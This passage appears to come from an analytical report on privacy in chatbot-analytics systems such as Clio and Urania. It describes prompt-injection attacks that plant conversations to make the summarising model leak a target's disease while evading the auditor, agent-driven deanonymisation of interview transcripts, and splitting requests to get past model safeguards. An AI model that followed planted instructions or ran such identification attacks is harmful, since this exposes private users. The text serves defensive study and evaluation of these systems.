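The researchers left the auditor out of these runs and tested it separately on the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. The auditor gave none of them a 1 or a 2, the scores that lead Clio to remove a description, and gave 57.7% a 5, the safest score. Replacing it with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not help.

Anthropic's auditor had done far better in the company's own test, where the inserted details included names and addresses. The descriptions from Cliopatra contained an age, a gender, symptoms and a disease. The auditor's explanations for its high scores were that the descriptions had no names or places, that age and gender are common demographic facts, and that the medical conditions were generic.

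That reasoning is sound on its own terms, because the description fits many people. The description is dangerous only because the attacker knows that 49 of the 50 conversations in the cluster are fake and that the other one probably belongs to the target. The auditor cannot learn this from the description, and neither could a more capable model.

A human reviewer who sees only the descriptions has the same problem, and the attacker can make the leak even harder to spot. In a second version of the attack, the hidden instructions told the model to leave out the age and gender and include a marker only the attacker would recognise, so a reviewer would see an ordinary-looking request that mentioned a disease. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned age or gender fell from 100% to 18%, and 81% contained the marker. The overall success rate was 64%, compared with 63% for the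 first version.

Someone who could inspect the facets would be more likely to notice that 49 of them were nearly the same. Clio's published design has no check for duplicates, and Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could get past such a check by paraphrasing the planted chats. They have only partial evidence for this, from the disguised version of the attack, where the wording varied somewhat and every confident answer was still right.

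### Anthropic's reply and the sampling arithmetic

In its August 2026 threat model, Anthropic calls this attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

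In Cliopatra's experiments, the target's chat and all 49 planted chats were always in the data. Random sampling can leave out any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that users hold 100 million eligible conversations during the window and Anthropic samples 250,000. Each conversation then has a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so an attacker would have to plant 49 × 400 = 19,600 conversations to expect 49 in the sample.

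Even then, the number of planted conversations in the sample will typically vary by about 7 in either direction, and it will be exactly 49 only about 6% of the time. If it is lower, the target's conversation cannot bring the cluster up to 50, and Clio drops the cluster. If it is higher, the cluster appears whether or not it includes the target's conversation. An attacker could allow for this by planting 24,000 conversations and expecting 60 in the sample. The sample would then include at least 49 of them about 93% of the time. With 61 conversations in the cluster, however, the model that writes the description would miss the target's facet nearly one time in five.

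The attacker can't influence whether the sample includes the target's conversation. In this example, it does 0.25% of the time, so even a perfect attack would fail in 399 out of 400 attempts. If the attack also extracted the secret from only 2% of targets in the sample, as it did with 100,000 chats, it would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. With 19,600 planted conversations per attempt, that would take 392 million conversations, nearly four times the traffic assumed in this example.

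A large organisation could easily make a single attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its abilities. An attempt using 19,600 conversations would be much smaller. But those companies stood to gain something of great commercial value, while a business partner would have only a tiny chance of learning one person's debts. The partner could also be caught, as Anthropic traced the companies' accounts.

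Annamalai and colleagues give two main answers. The first is that outside researchers who take part in a study know its design, so a dishonest one, or someone they confided in, would already know the question. The second is that privacy should be judged by the worst case, so exposing even a handful of people counts as a serious breach. If the sample misses the target, the attacker can abstain and has wasted only the effort. If it includes the target and exactly 49 planted conversations, the attacker can extract the secret with confidence. The researchers call the chance of this "non-negligible", but with the invented traffic it would happen about once in 7,000 attempts.

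The point about outside researchers weakens Anthropic's argument from secrecy. Anthropic replies that researchers do not run the queries, and that its staff review each study's design closely and try every study on WildChat first. These checks could catch a suspicious question, but they would not detect someone planting conversations in Claude's real traffic. But even a researcher who knew every detail of the study would still have only a 1 in 400 chance that the sample included the baker.

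The worst-case argument is strongest when an average hides a few people who are in much greater danger than the rest. Sampling mostly spreads the risk evenly, because every conversation has the same chance of selection, but people who keep returning to a subject face a greater risk. If the baker had 20 separate conversations about the bankruptcy, the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 5%. The risk would also grow if Anthropic drew many samples from the same period. With 100 independent samples, any given conversation would have about a 22% chance of appearing in at least one. Anthropic says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it hopes to scale up the programme.

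Ted objects that Anthropic's 2024 analysis did not rely on sampling and presented Clio's design as private in itself. Other operators could reasonably conclude that it would protect users without sampling. The table shows how much protection would be lost without sampling, using invented traffic and a minimum cluster size of 50.

| Conversations analysed | Planted conversations needed to expect 49 in the analysis | Chance that it includes the target's |
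|---|---|---|
| 250,000 out of 100 million | 19,600 | 1 in 400 |
| 250,000 out of 10 million | 1,960 | 1 in 40 |
| 250,000 out of 1 million | 196 | 1 in 4 |
| All 10,000 on a small service | 49 | Certain |

A small medical chatbot that analysed all its conversations would be in the last row of the table. The attack extracted 8% of diseases from runs of 10,000 chats with Claude models. Annamalai and colleagues consider runs of 1,000 or 10,000 chats inherently unsafe, and this part of their case is well supported. It is uncertain where Anthropic falls in the table, because it does not publish the number of eligible conversations. A study limited to one product or one type of user would draw from a smaller pool, which would make the attack easier.

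Keeping the results inside the company would not rule out the attack either. An outsider could plant the conversations, and a curious employee with access to the clusters could read the descriptions. The two would have to cooperate, but the employee would not need permission to open raw conversations.

### Making the attack harder

The larger minimum cluster sizes that Anthropic plans for future studies would make planting much harder. With a minimum of 1,000 conversations from 1,000 users, an attacker would have to plant about 400,000 conversations in the invented traffic instead of 19,600, using a very large number of accounts. If the model that writes the description still read only 50 facets, there would be a 5% chance that the target's was among them. The higher minimum would also remove more of the uncommon topics that researchers might want to study.

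Operators could also try to stop their models from following planted instructions. The revised paper gives a pessimistic assessment of this approach, because attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences. Some newer designs keep instructions strictly separate from the data a model processes, but developers built them mainly for AI agents that carry out tasks, and it is unclear how to adapt them to open-ended analysis of millions of chats. However, the attacker has to tailor the hidden instructions to each model family. In the experiments, the attacker could test them on the models the pipeline used. Nobody has measured how well they would work if the attacker did not know which models the pipeline used.

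Planted instructions can do much less when the categories are fixed, since a successful one could only change a label. Annamalai and colleagues argue that planted accounts could still defeat OpenAI's rule of publishing only results that combine at least 100 users. An attacker who controlled 99 accounts could make each of them match the labels expected for the target. If OpenAI then published a result for that combination of labels, it would suggest that a real user matched them too.

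The researchers see similar weaknesses in Google's ATLAS, which analyses conversations with the assistant Gemini, and in Microsoft's analysis of health conversations. In Microsoft's system, a single model both groups and describes the conversations, so an attacker might be able to use a planted instruction to directly control which conversations it groups together. The researchers have not tested the attack on any of these three systems.

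## Matching conversations to named people

Researchers sometimes publish individual conversations or interviews with the names removed, and a court can order a company to hand over its logs. Anyone who can read the full text can attempt a **linkage attack** without planting anything. They match the text with another source about the same person, such as a business register or a staff page, to find out who wrote it.

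### How a few ordinary details fit one person

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 657,000 users. It had replaced each user's name with a number, but kept the same number for all of that user's searches over three months. Two New York Times reporters traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*). She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed they were hers.

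Film ratings can also identify people, even though they contain no names or places. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied the ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, which the film-rental company Netflix had released for a contest. Knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates was enough to single out the subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough in 68% of cases.

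Hundreds of people may have given the same film the same score, but a combination of ratings is distinctive because each extra detail rules out most of the remaining records. Suppose a wrong record matches any one detail with probability p, and the details are independent. Then about N × pᵐ wrong records out of N will match all m details by chance. With 480,000 records and p = 1/10, six details leave about 0.5 wrong records on average, and eight leave about 0.005. Rarely watched films rule out more people, so Narayanan and Shmatikov gave them extra weight. They also accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second best.

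The baker's details narrow the possible people in the same way, by multiplication, as crossing categories in a table can leave one conversation in a cell. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 10,000 own bakeries. If 1 in 50 of the owners is 47 years old, 200 remain. If a quarter of those have exactly one business partner, 50 remain, and if a fifth of the 50 are in small towns, 10 remain. If the baker also mentions a region that contains a tenth of the country's bakeries, we should expect about one owner to fit.

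A detail helps with matching only if the attacker can find it in another source. The $312,400 debt is the most distinctive detail in the conversation, but a stranger can't use it because no public record lists it. The partner, who has seen some of the accounts, might recognise it at once.

These attacks used to take skill and patience. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser. They chose 40 AOL search histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and removed any in which users had plainly identified themselves. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. In a smaller version of the Netflix test, with 1,000 subscribers and two slightly inaccurate ratings for each target, an agent running GPT-5 found the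 right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method.

### Scientists who described their research

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. The 125 scientists interviewed were unusually exposed to identification because the tool had asked each of them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

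In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had one model pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work. A second model searched the web for publications that fitted each project and rated its confidence in each match. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The model rated its confidence "very high" for seven interviews. Li compared those interviews with the publications and accepted six matches, rejecting the seventh because the scientist's paper was probably still under review. A match identifies one person if the publication is a thesis, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview shows the speaker's role.

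In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile. Neither team had the participants' real names, so "correct" means a researcher found the match convincing.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of those cases the model had found the published data set instead of a person. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times and generally accepted a name only if it came up at least three times. That left 43 people, or 3.4% of the total. Repeating the search filters out random errors, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

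Li reported the first results to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them, which they could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

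### Tests in which the researchers knew the answers

To measure errors, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identities they already knew, so they found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether an attacker could still identify the users. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of 338 users and named the wrong person for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile.

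The larger tests used a pipeline that starts much as Clio does, with summaries and embeddings. A model summarises everything a user has posted into a short profile, and software finds the 100 candidates whose profiles are closest in meaning. A second model picks the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model compares the two profiles in detail and gives a confidence score. The attacker ignores any match that scores below a chosen threshold.

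The researchers ran this pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the pipeline found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. Matching by embedding similarity alone found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. A larger pool of candidates offered only modest protection. With a looser threshold, at which 90% of accepted matches were correct, the pipeline found 68% of targets among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

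The amount of text made a bigger difference. In another test, the researchers split the activity of each Reddit user who discussed films into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts. With the same 90% threshold, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A single short question to an assistant is therefore much safer than months of conversations under one user number.

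People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so these success rates are probably too high for people who are. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of false matches should carry over. That rate matters most when few of the targets are among the candidates at all. Let π be the share of targets who are. Let T be the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, M the share whom it matches to the wrong person, and F the share of absent targets for whom it still names somebody. The share of named matches that are right is then

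πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

The researchers report that even if only one target in 10,000 were present, an attack could still find 9% of those present, with 90% of its matches right. That requires F to be about one in a million or less, but they tested only about 5,000 absent users. Even if the attack named nobody for any of them, the true F could be as high as 0.06%, and then only about 1.5% of the matches would be right. The result for one target in 10,000 is therefore much less certain than the results for targets known to be present.

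Ordinary chats with an assistant have been tested less. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group, which had at most 12 users, and selected 30 that seemed relevant to privacy. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to an agent with web search. The agent named one person by combining an approximate location, an employer, a research topic and events that matched a public career history. The researchers confirmed that this person belonged to the group, but apparently could not confirm that the person had written those conversations. They also didn't know which sessions came from the same user, so one name from 30 conversations can't be treated as a success rate.

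Ko and colleagues point out that a conversation gathers details that a search log does not. A search engine responds to a question about knee pain with a list of links, while an assistant may ask how the injury happened, and the user may answer with a date, a place and a sport. The baker's assistant would have good reason to ask where the business is registered and whether the partner guaranteed any of the loans.

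### What web search contributes

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to measure how much this ability depends on web search. They chose 822 people who had answered questions under their own identities on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to web pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to invent an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones, and were right 49.3% of the time.

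The five best attackers named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three openly available models did so in 15% to 28% without any web access, so search helped a lot but was not essential. For six configurations with search, the names that attackers marked as high confidence were much more reliable than the rest. Between 89% and 97% of those names were right, compared with 18% to 45% of all the names proposed.

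Search sometimes supplies a name that the model would not have produced on its own, and sometimes confirms one it had already guessed. Wen and Li separated the two by checking whether the model had typed the name into a query before any search result contained it. When it had, two of the models still named the person about 80% of the time after the researchers took search away. When the name had first appeared in a search result, those two models named the person without search only 25% and 18% of the time.

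The hard part was getting the right person into the results. Even the best configuration did this for only 53% of interviews. When the right name was in the results, the attackers chose it 91% of the time. When they chose someone else instead, they usually named a specific but unrelated person, who could then be blamed for someone else's remarks.

These figures are for people with a public profile. More than a quarter of the 822 were journalists or film-makers, and the invented interviews were based on web pages that a search engine could find. Professors were the easiest to identify, because universities list their posts and publications. On average, an attacker confidently named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their credits with large casts. People with very little information about them online would probably be harder to identify than either group.

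People who have published a lot also risk being identified from their writing itself. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, reports a test on about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 read one review at a time, without web search or a list of candidates, and named the right author for 55% of them. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's other writing had been in the model's training data. This method could identify a baker who had written a popular blog for years, but not one who had never published, because the model would have no other writing to compare with the baker's messages.

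### Removing more than the names

The usual way to anonymise text is to run software that finds and masks named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Wen and Li tested this on 143 AgentDoxx interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had already identified the interviewee. After masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of them, though the average attacker's success rate fell from 75% to 62%. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and a period of years.

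Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and cut the average success rate to 34%. But some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. False details also make a text unreliable for research.

Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy brought the average down to 22%. In more than a third of the cases where a model then declined to give a name, the name was already in its search results. An attacker would not add such an instruction, and Li got around the safeguards built into commercial models by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

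*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a more thorough defence called AURA. A model with web search first lists the kinds of detail that could identify this speaker. Another model repeatedly rewrites the transcript until it can no longer infer those details, and software compares the rewrite with the original to find which passages had to change. A model then writes several replacements for those passages only. AURA chooses the version that reveals least, and breaks ties in favour of the one that keeps the most useful content.

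The researchers tested AURA on 53 real interviews from the Anthropic Interviewer data that earlier attacks had matched to a person or a small group. To measure usefulness, they counted the pairs of facts a reader could still recover, each linking something about the speaker's background to something the speaker said. The table gives the range of results for three attacking models.

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
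|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a short prompt | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser based on a language model | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Rewriting with differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| Rewriting with differential privacy, ε = 140 per token | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA therefore loses about a quarter of the pairs. It mainly loses information about who the speakers were rather than what they said. In a version that protected eight standard attributes, a reader could recover 95% of the statements but only 75% of the background facts. A researcher could still learn that people worry about hiding a bankruptcy from a partner, but might not be able to tell whether bakers worry about it more than lawyers do.

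AURA gives no mathematical guarantee, and the strongest of the three attackers still identified six or seven people. A better model, or a new web page about one of the speakers, could raise that number after publication, when nobody can withdraw the text.

### A name and a secret

Identifying who wrote a text exposes only what is in that text and in anything else released under the same label. Even a perfect match on a conversation about a sourdough recipe would not reveal the baker's bankruptcy. But if the operator had released all the baker's conversations under one user number, as AOL did with searches, someone could identify the baker from the recipe and then use the number to find the conversation about the bankruptcy.

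In the Netflix attack, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared a few dozen people's public ratings on the film website IMDb with the anonymous Netflix records and found two very strong matches. Nobody could confirm them, but the best candidate for one person was 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. If that match was right, the few ratings that person had chosen to make public exposed every private rating in the same record.

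Even a correct match can lead to a false conclusion about the person. Thelma Arnold's searches included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", and a reader who knew her name might have thought she was seriously ill. She told the reporters she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. The baker could likewise have asked about bankruptcy on behalf of a cousin.

Sometimes the secret is a person's name. For example, a paper's authors have read what an anonymous reviewer thinks of it, but they don't know who the reviewer is.

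### Whether a match can start from a cluster summary

Each of these attacks started with a record of one person, but most conversation analytics systems publish descriptions of groups. To see what difference this makes, suppose an attacker has the bakery conversation in one of three forms: the full transcript, the facet that Clio's first stage might extract from it, or the summary of a cluster of 1,000 conversations that includes it. The numbers of possible owners are for the same invented country as before.

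| Starting point | What it contains | Who fits | What a correct match reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Trade, age, partner, type of town, region, plan and debt | About 1 owner | The plan and the $312,400 |
| Facet: "how the owner of a small-town bakery can file for bankruptcy without a business partner finding out" | Trade, partner, type of town and plan | About 500 owners | The plan |
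| Cluster summary: "Explain bankruptcy options for small businesses" | A topic that 1,000 users raised | Any small-business owner | No one person to match |

An agent with the transcript could search business registers for two-owner bakeries in small towns in the region, then look for a local newspaper article that gives an owner's age. At each step, the agent compares a detail in the transcript with one about a real person, and rules that person out if the details don't match.

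The facet still describes one person, but it no longer includes their age or region. An agent would find about 500 bakery owners who fit and have no way to choose between them. The partner might feel sure of recognising the baker, even though the other owners would fit equally well. If the extractor kept the age, about 10 owners would fit, and if it also kept the region, about one would.

Summarising a person's words does not by itself prevent matching. Lermen and colleagues' pipeline summarised every user before comparing them, and still found many of the right accounts. A facet is safer than those user summaries because it is short and covers one conversation. Microsoft's pipeline wrote profiles from all of a user's conversations, and if those profiles had left the company, they would have been much more useful to an attacker than facets.

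With the cluster summary, the attack fails for a more basic reason. Matching asks whether two records describe the same person, and the summary does not describe a person. We can write the attacker's reasoning about the baker as

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(summary if the baker's conversation is in the cluster) / P(summary if it is not).

The cluster contains 999 other conversations about small-business insolvency, so the model would write much the same summary either way. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the attacker's odds barely change. This holds for every other business owner, so a better search engine or a more capable agent would not help the attacker.

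A longer summary can make a match look possible when it is not. Suppose it listed three kinds of users: bakery owners, people with six-figure debts and people hiding their plans from a partner. An agent told to identify "the user" might look for someone who fitted all three descriptions and find one. But the descriptions may come from three different users, and the agent would then have accused someone who had never raised these subjects with the AI.

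None of the experiments with transcripts started from a cluster summary. The closest test is the Imperial College audit of Anthropic's published clusters, in which the researchers did not identify any user.

The argument holds only if the summary describes a group. A summary that mentions "a 47-year-old bakery owner with debts of $312,400" contains part of one person's record, and an attacker can use it like a facet. The ratio in the formula would then be very large. Cliopatra works by producing such a summary.

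Members of a very small group are also at risk, even if the summary contains no detail from any single conversation. Suppose a cluster's title said that employees of a named bakery with 15 staff were asking how to recover unpaid wages. An attacker could copy the 15 names from the bakery's website and wouldn't need to work out who had written which conversation. The owner could then suspect all 15 of preparing a claim, including any who had never used the assistant.

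## Differential privacy as a limit on what any one conversation can reveal

Each defence described so far can fail. With differential privacy, the operator adds random noise at chosen points in the analysis, which provably limits how much any one conversation can change the probability of any output. The limit holds regardless of what the attacker already knows, how many conversations the attacker plants, or what models anyone builds later. The strength of the protection depends on ε, a number the operator chooses.

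### The definition and the odds

Let M be an analysis with some randomness in it, so that the same data can produce different outputs. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. In the definition that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

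Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Suppose E is the event that a published report mentions a bakery in debt, and that E would happen 1% of the time without the baker's conversation. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, E can happen at most 2.7% of the time with the conversation, because e is about 2.7. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the conversation can't make any output much less likely either. δ is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for rare outputs that exceed the limit on the ratio.

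The same ratio limits what an attacker can learn. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who reads the output multiplies their earlier odds that the baker's conversation is in the data by the ratio of the two probabilities. When δ is 0, that ratio is at most e^ε. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, so at ε = 1 the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

| ε | Most that the odds can grow | Highest possible belief after starting at 1% |
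|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.6% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | Above 99.9999% |

At ε = 25, the limit is practically empty, since it permits an attacker to go from near-ignorance to near-certainty.

The definition covers the content of a conversation as well as its presence. Suppose an attacker knows that the baker's conversation is in the data and considers 10,000 possible amounts for the debt equally likely. Changing the amount in the conversation is equivalent to removing one conversation and adding another, so the limit applies twice. At ε = 1, the probability the attacker assigns to any one amount can grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The attacker's confidence in $312,400 could therefore rise from 0.01% to at most 0.074%, a gain of 2.9 bits out of the 13.3 needed to identify the amount.

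### Noise, composition and post-processing

To publish a count privately, an operator can add a random whole number x to it, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). At ε = 1, the noise is 0 about 46% of the time and +1 or −1 about 17% of the time each, and values farther from 0 are increasingly rare.

In the table of food businesses, one bakery owner had asked about bankruptcy. With a true count of 1, the operator publishes a 1 with probability 46%. If that owner had never written, the true count would be 0, and the operator would publish a 1 with probability 17%. The first probability is e times the second, as the definition allows. The noise typically moves a count by about 1.4, whatever the count's size, so it hides the bakery owner but makes no practical difference to a total of 40,000 legal questions.

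Adding noise to a number doesn't help much if the operator publishes that number repeatedly with new noise each time, because a reader can average the noise away. Under a rule called **composition**, two releases with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together have a parameter of at most ε₁ + ε₂, so ten releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 10. An operator has to set a total, often called the privacy budget, and divide it among everything it publishes.

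Composition also explains how noise stops someone from rebuilding a database from its counts. Recovering 250,000 yes-or-no secrets takes at least about 14,000 counts. If the operator kept the total for all of them to ε = 1 under this simple rule, each count would get ε = 1/14,000 and would typically be off by about 20,000. Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack needs errors much smaller than 500. The operator doesn't have to add the ε values when each conversation belongs to only one of the groups being counted, because it then affects only one count.

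Under a second rule, **post-processing**, anything someone computes from a private output is as private as that output. A reader can feed the published counts to a more capable model, combine them with news reports, or run an agent on them for a month, and the ratio will still be at most e^ε, because none of this uses the conversations again.

### How Urania applies this to conversations

A team at Google built Urania, which follows Clio's outline but adds noise wherever it combines conversations. The first steps, summarising and embedding each conversation separately, need no noise because the results stay inside the system.

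Next, a private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. In ordinary k-means, an unusual conversation can pull a centre towards itself. The private version adds noise so that no single conversation has much effect on where the centres end up. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments. It then counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to each count, and skips any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold.

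For each remaining cluster, Urania samples conversations, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword comes up, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest counts. Another model then writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries. An empty cluster can pass the size check by chance, in which case Urania gives it random keywords, so a published description may not correspond to any real conversations.

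Liu and colleagues prove that the total ε is the sum of the values used for the centres, sizes and keyword counts. Writing the descriptions adds nothing to this total because it is post-processing.

The noisy size check reveals less than Clio's fixed minimum when someone plants conversations. Suppose the threshold is 50 and an attacker has planted 49 conversations around the baker's. Under a fixed rule, the cluster appears only if the baker's conversation is there. With noise at ε = 1, it appears 73% of the time with the baker's conversation and 27% of the time without it. The attacker still learns something from whether the cluster appears, but no more than the definition of differential privacy allows.

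The keyword list also needs protection if it comes from the conversations being analysed, because a word that only one person used would give that person away. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of making the list. One takes it from the public data set WildChat, which reveals nothing about the conversations being analysed. Another has a model suggest up to five keywords per conversation and publishes only those whose noisy count passes a threshold. By their formula, with ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, that threshold is 55 conversations. A word from a single conversation would be published in fewer than two runs in a million. δ is needed to allow for that small chance, because ε alone limits the probability of publishing the word to a multiple of what it would be without the baker's conversation, which is zero.

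### Why the model's discretion does not matter

Clio's protection depends partly on whether a model follows an instruction to leave out names, but Urania's proof doesn't depend on how well any model behaves. The proof would hold even if the model that picks the keywords ignored its instructions entirely, as long as the software accepts at most five keywords from the list for each conversation.

Without the noise, the short keyword list would not be enough to protect the baker's $312,400 figure. In an extreme case, a malicious model could encode the figure in its choice of keywords, since there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five from 200. But Urania publishes only noisy totals for the cluster, and at a small ε the noise would hide the baker's five contributions. A planted instruction can change the keywords of the conversations that contain it, but it cannot make the final model repeat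 the baker's words, because that model never receives them.

In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, a post for a general audience, Knop and Liu (2025) say that the differential privacy guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. The theorem only limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any output, and at a large ε the permitted change is enormous.

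### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its summaries with those of Simple-Clio, their simplified copy of Clio without differential privacy. Topic coverage is the share of topics in Simple-Clio's summaries that also appear in Urania's. Each total in the table is the sum of the amounts for centres and keyword counts, plus 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

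| Setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | Clusters | Model judges preferring Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 | About 3,700 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 | About 3,300 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 | – | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 | About 300 | 64% |

Even the strongest privacy setting has a total ε of 5, at which an attacker could in principle go from 1% to 60% certainty. At that setting, Urania loses more than nine-tenths of the topics. Coverage was 0.907 with no noise, so working from keywords accounts for only a small part of the loss. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which finds fewer usable centres as ε shrinks and puts some of them where there are no conversations. Between the two weakest privacy settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, which suggests that certain kinds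 of conversation drop out together.

Yet when a model judge saw a conversation with one summary from each system, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the setting and the keyword list. These results are compatible because the judge saw only one conversation at a time, so it could not detect that hundreds of topics were missing from the whole set. Randomly chosen conversations also tend to be about common subjects, which are the most likely to keep a cluster.

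The judge's preference may not mean much either. When a model scored each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the judge was choosing between two poor descriptions. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Simple-Clio's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that models choose broad titles because they seem comprehensive, and that people would be more likely to notice what was missing.

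### Testing whether one conversation shows

To test the protection in practice, Liu and colleagues made 100 synthetic conversations, one of them about a sensitive health matter. They ran each pipeline 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half the runs. An attacker then tried to identify those runs by measuring how closely any published summary resembled the sensitive conversation.

Knop and Liu report the result as an AUC, the probability that a run with the sensitive conversation scores higher than a run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on Simple-Clio, the unprotected pipeline. They call this evidence of significantly stronger protection, but the evidence is thin. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so the two scores could easily have come from systems that leak equally. The attack also barely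 worked on Simple-Clio, and the test used ε = 21, a setting at which the theorem guarantees almost no privacy.

Cliopatra, the attack that uses planted conversations, is a harder test. In the revised version of their paper, Annamalai and colleagues ran it on a simplified Urania that had no size check and used a public keyword list containing every age, gender and disease in the medical chats. They measured precision, the share of diseases named by the attacker that were correct.

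| Model family | Urania at ε = 25 | Urania at ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

On Clio, an attacker who found a disease in the right cluster could be sure of it. On Urania, noise sometimes puts a disease that nobody mentioned among a cluster's top keywords, and the attacker cannot tell it from a real one. If half of ε = 25 goes to the keyword counts and each conversation can supply five keywords, noise has about a 7.6% chance of raising any given count by at least one. Three or four of the 46 other diseases would then show up in a typical cluster by accident. At ε = 50, only about one such disease would show up in every three clusters, which would explain why precision recovers.

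At ε = 25, the attack's precision is around or below the 50% that an attacker who knew five symptoms could reach by guessing. Precision alone does not show how many patients the attack exposed, because an attacker can be right half the time while naming very few people.

The theorem allows an attacker to reach near-certainty at ε = 25, but this attack did badly. The formal limit covers the best possible attacker, who might know every other conversation in the data, while Cliopatra's attacker knew far less. A better attack could do more damage without contradicting the theorem. Annamalai and colleagues say that such large values of ε would probably give inadequate protection in the worst case, and that they chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor.

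### From one conversation to one user

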